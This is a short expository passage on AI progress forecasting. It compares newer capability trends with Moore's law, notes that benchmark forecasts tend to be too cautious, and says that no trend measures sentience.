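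The new trends therefore answer the most serious objection to Moore's law, which is that it measures chips instead of intelligence. Forecasters have also written down their predictions and checked them, as critics of anecdotal evidence rightly asked. Forecasts of how AI will do on next year's tests now have decent support, though they tend to be too cautious. A predicted date for human-level AI still depends on the forecaster's choice of tasks, threshold and growth curve, and on how far results on checkable tasks carry over to other work. The new trends are no better than Moore's law for predicting sentience, because none of them measures it.
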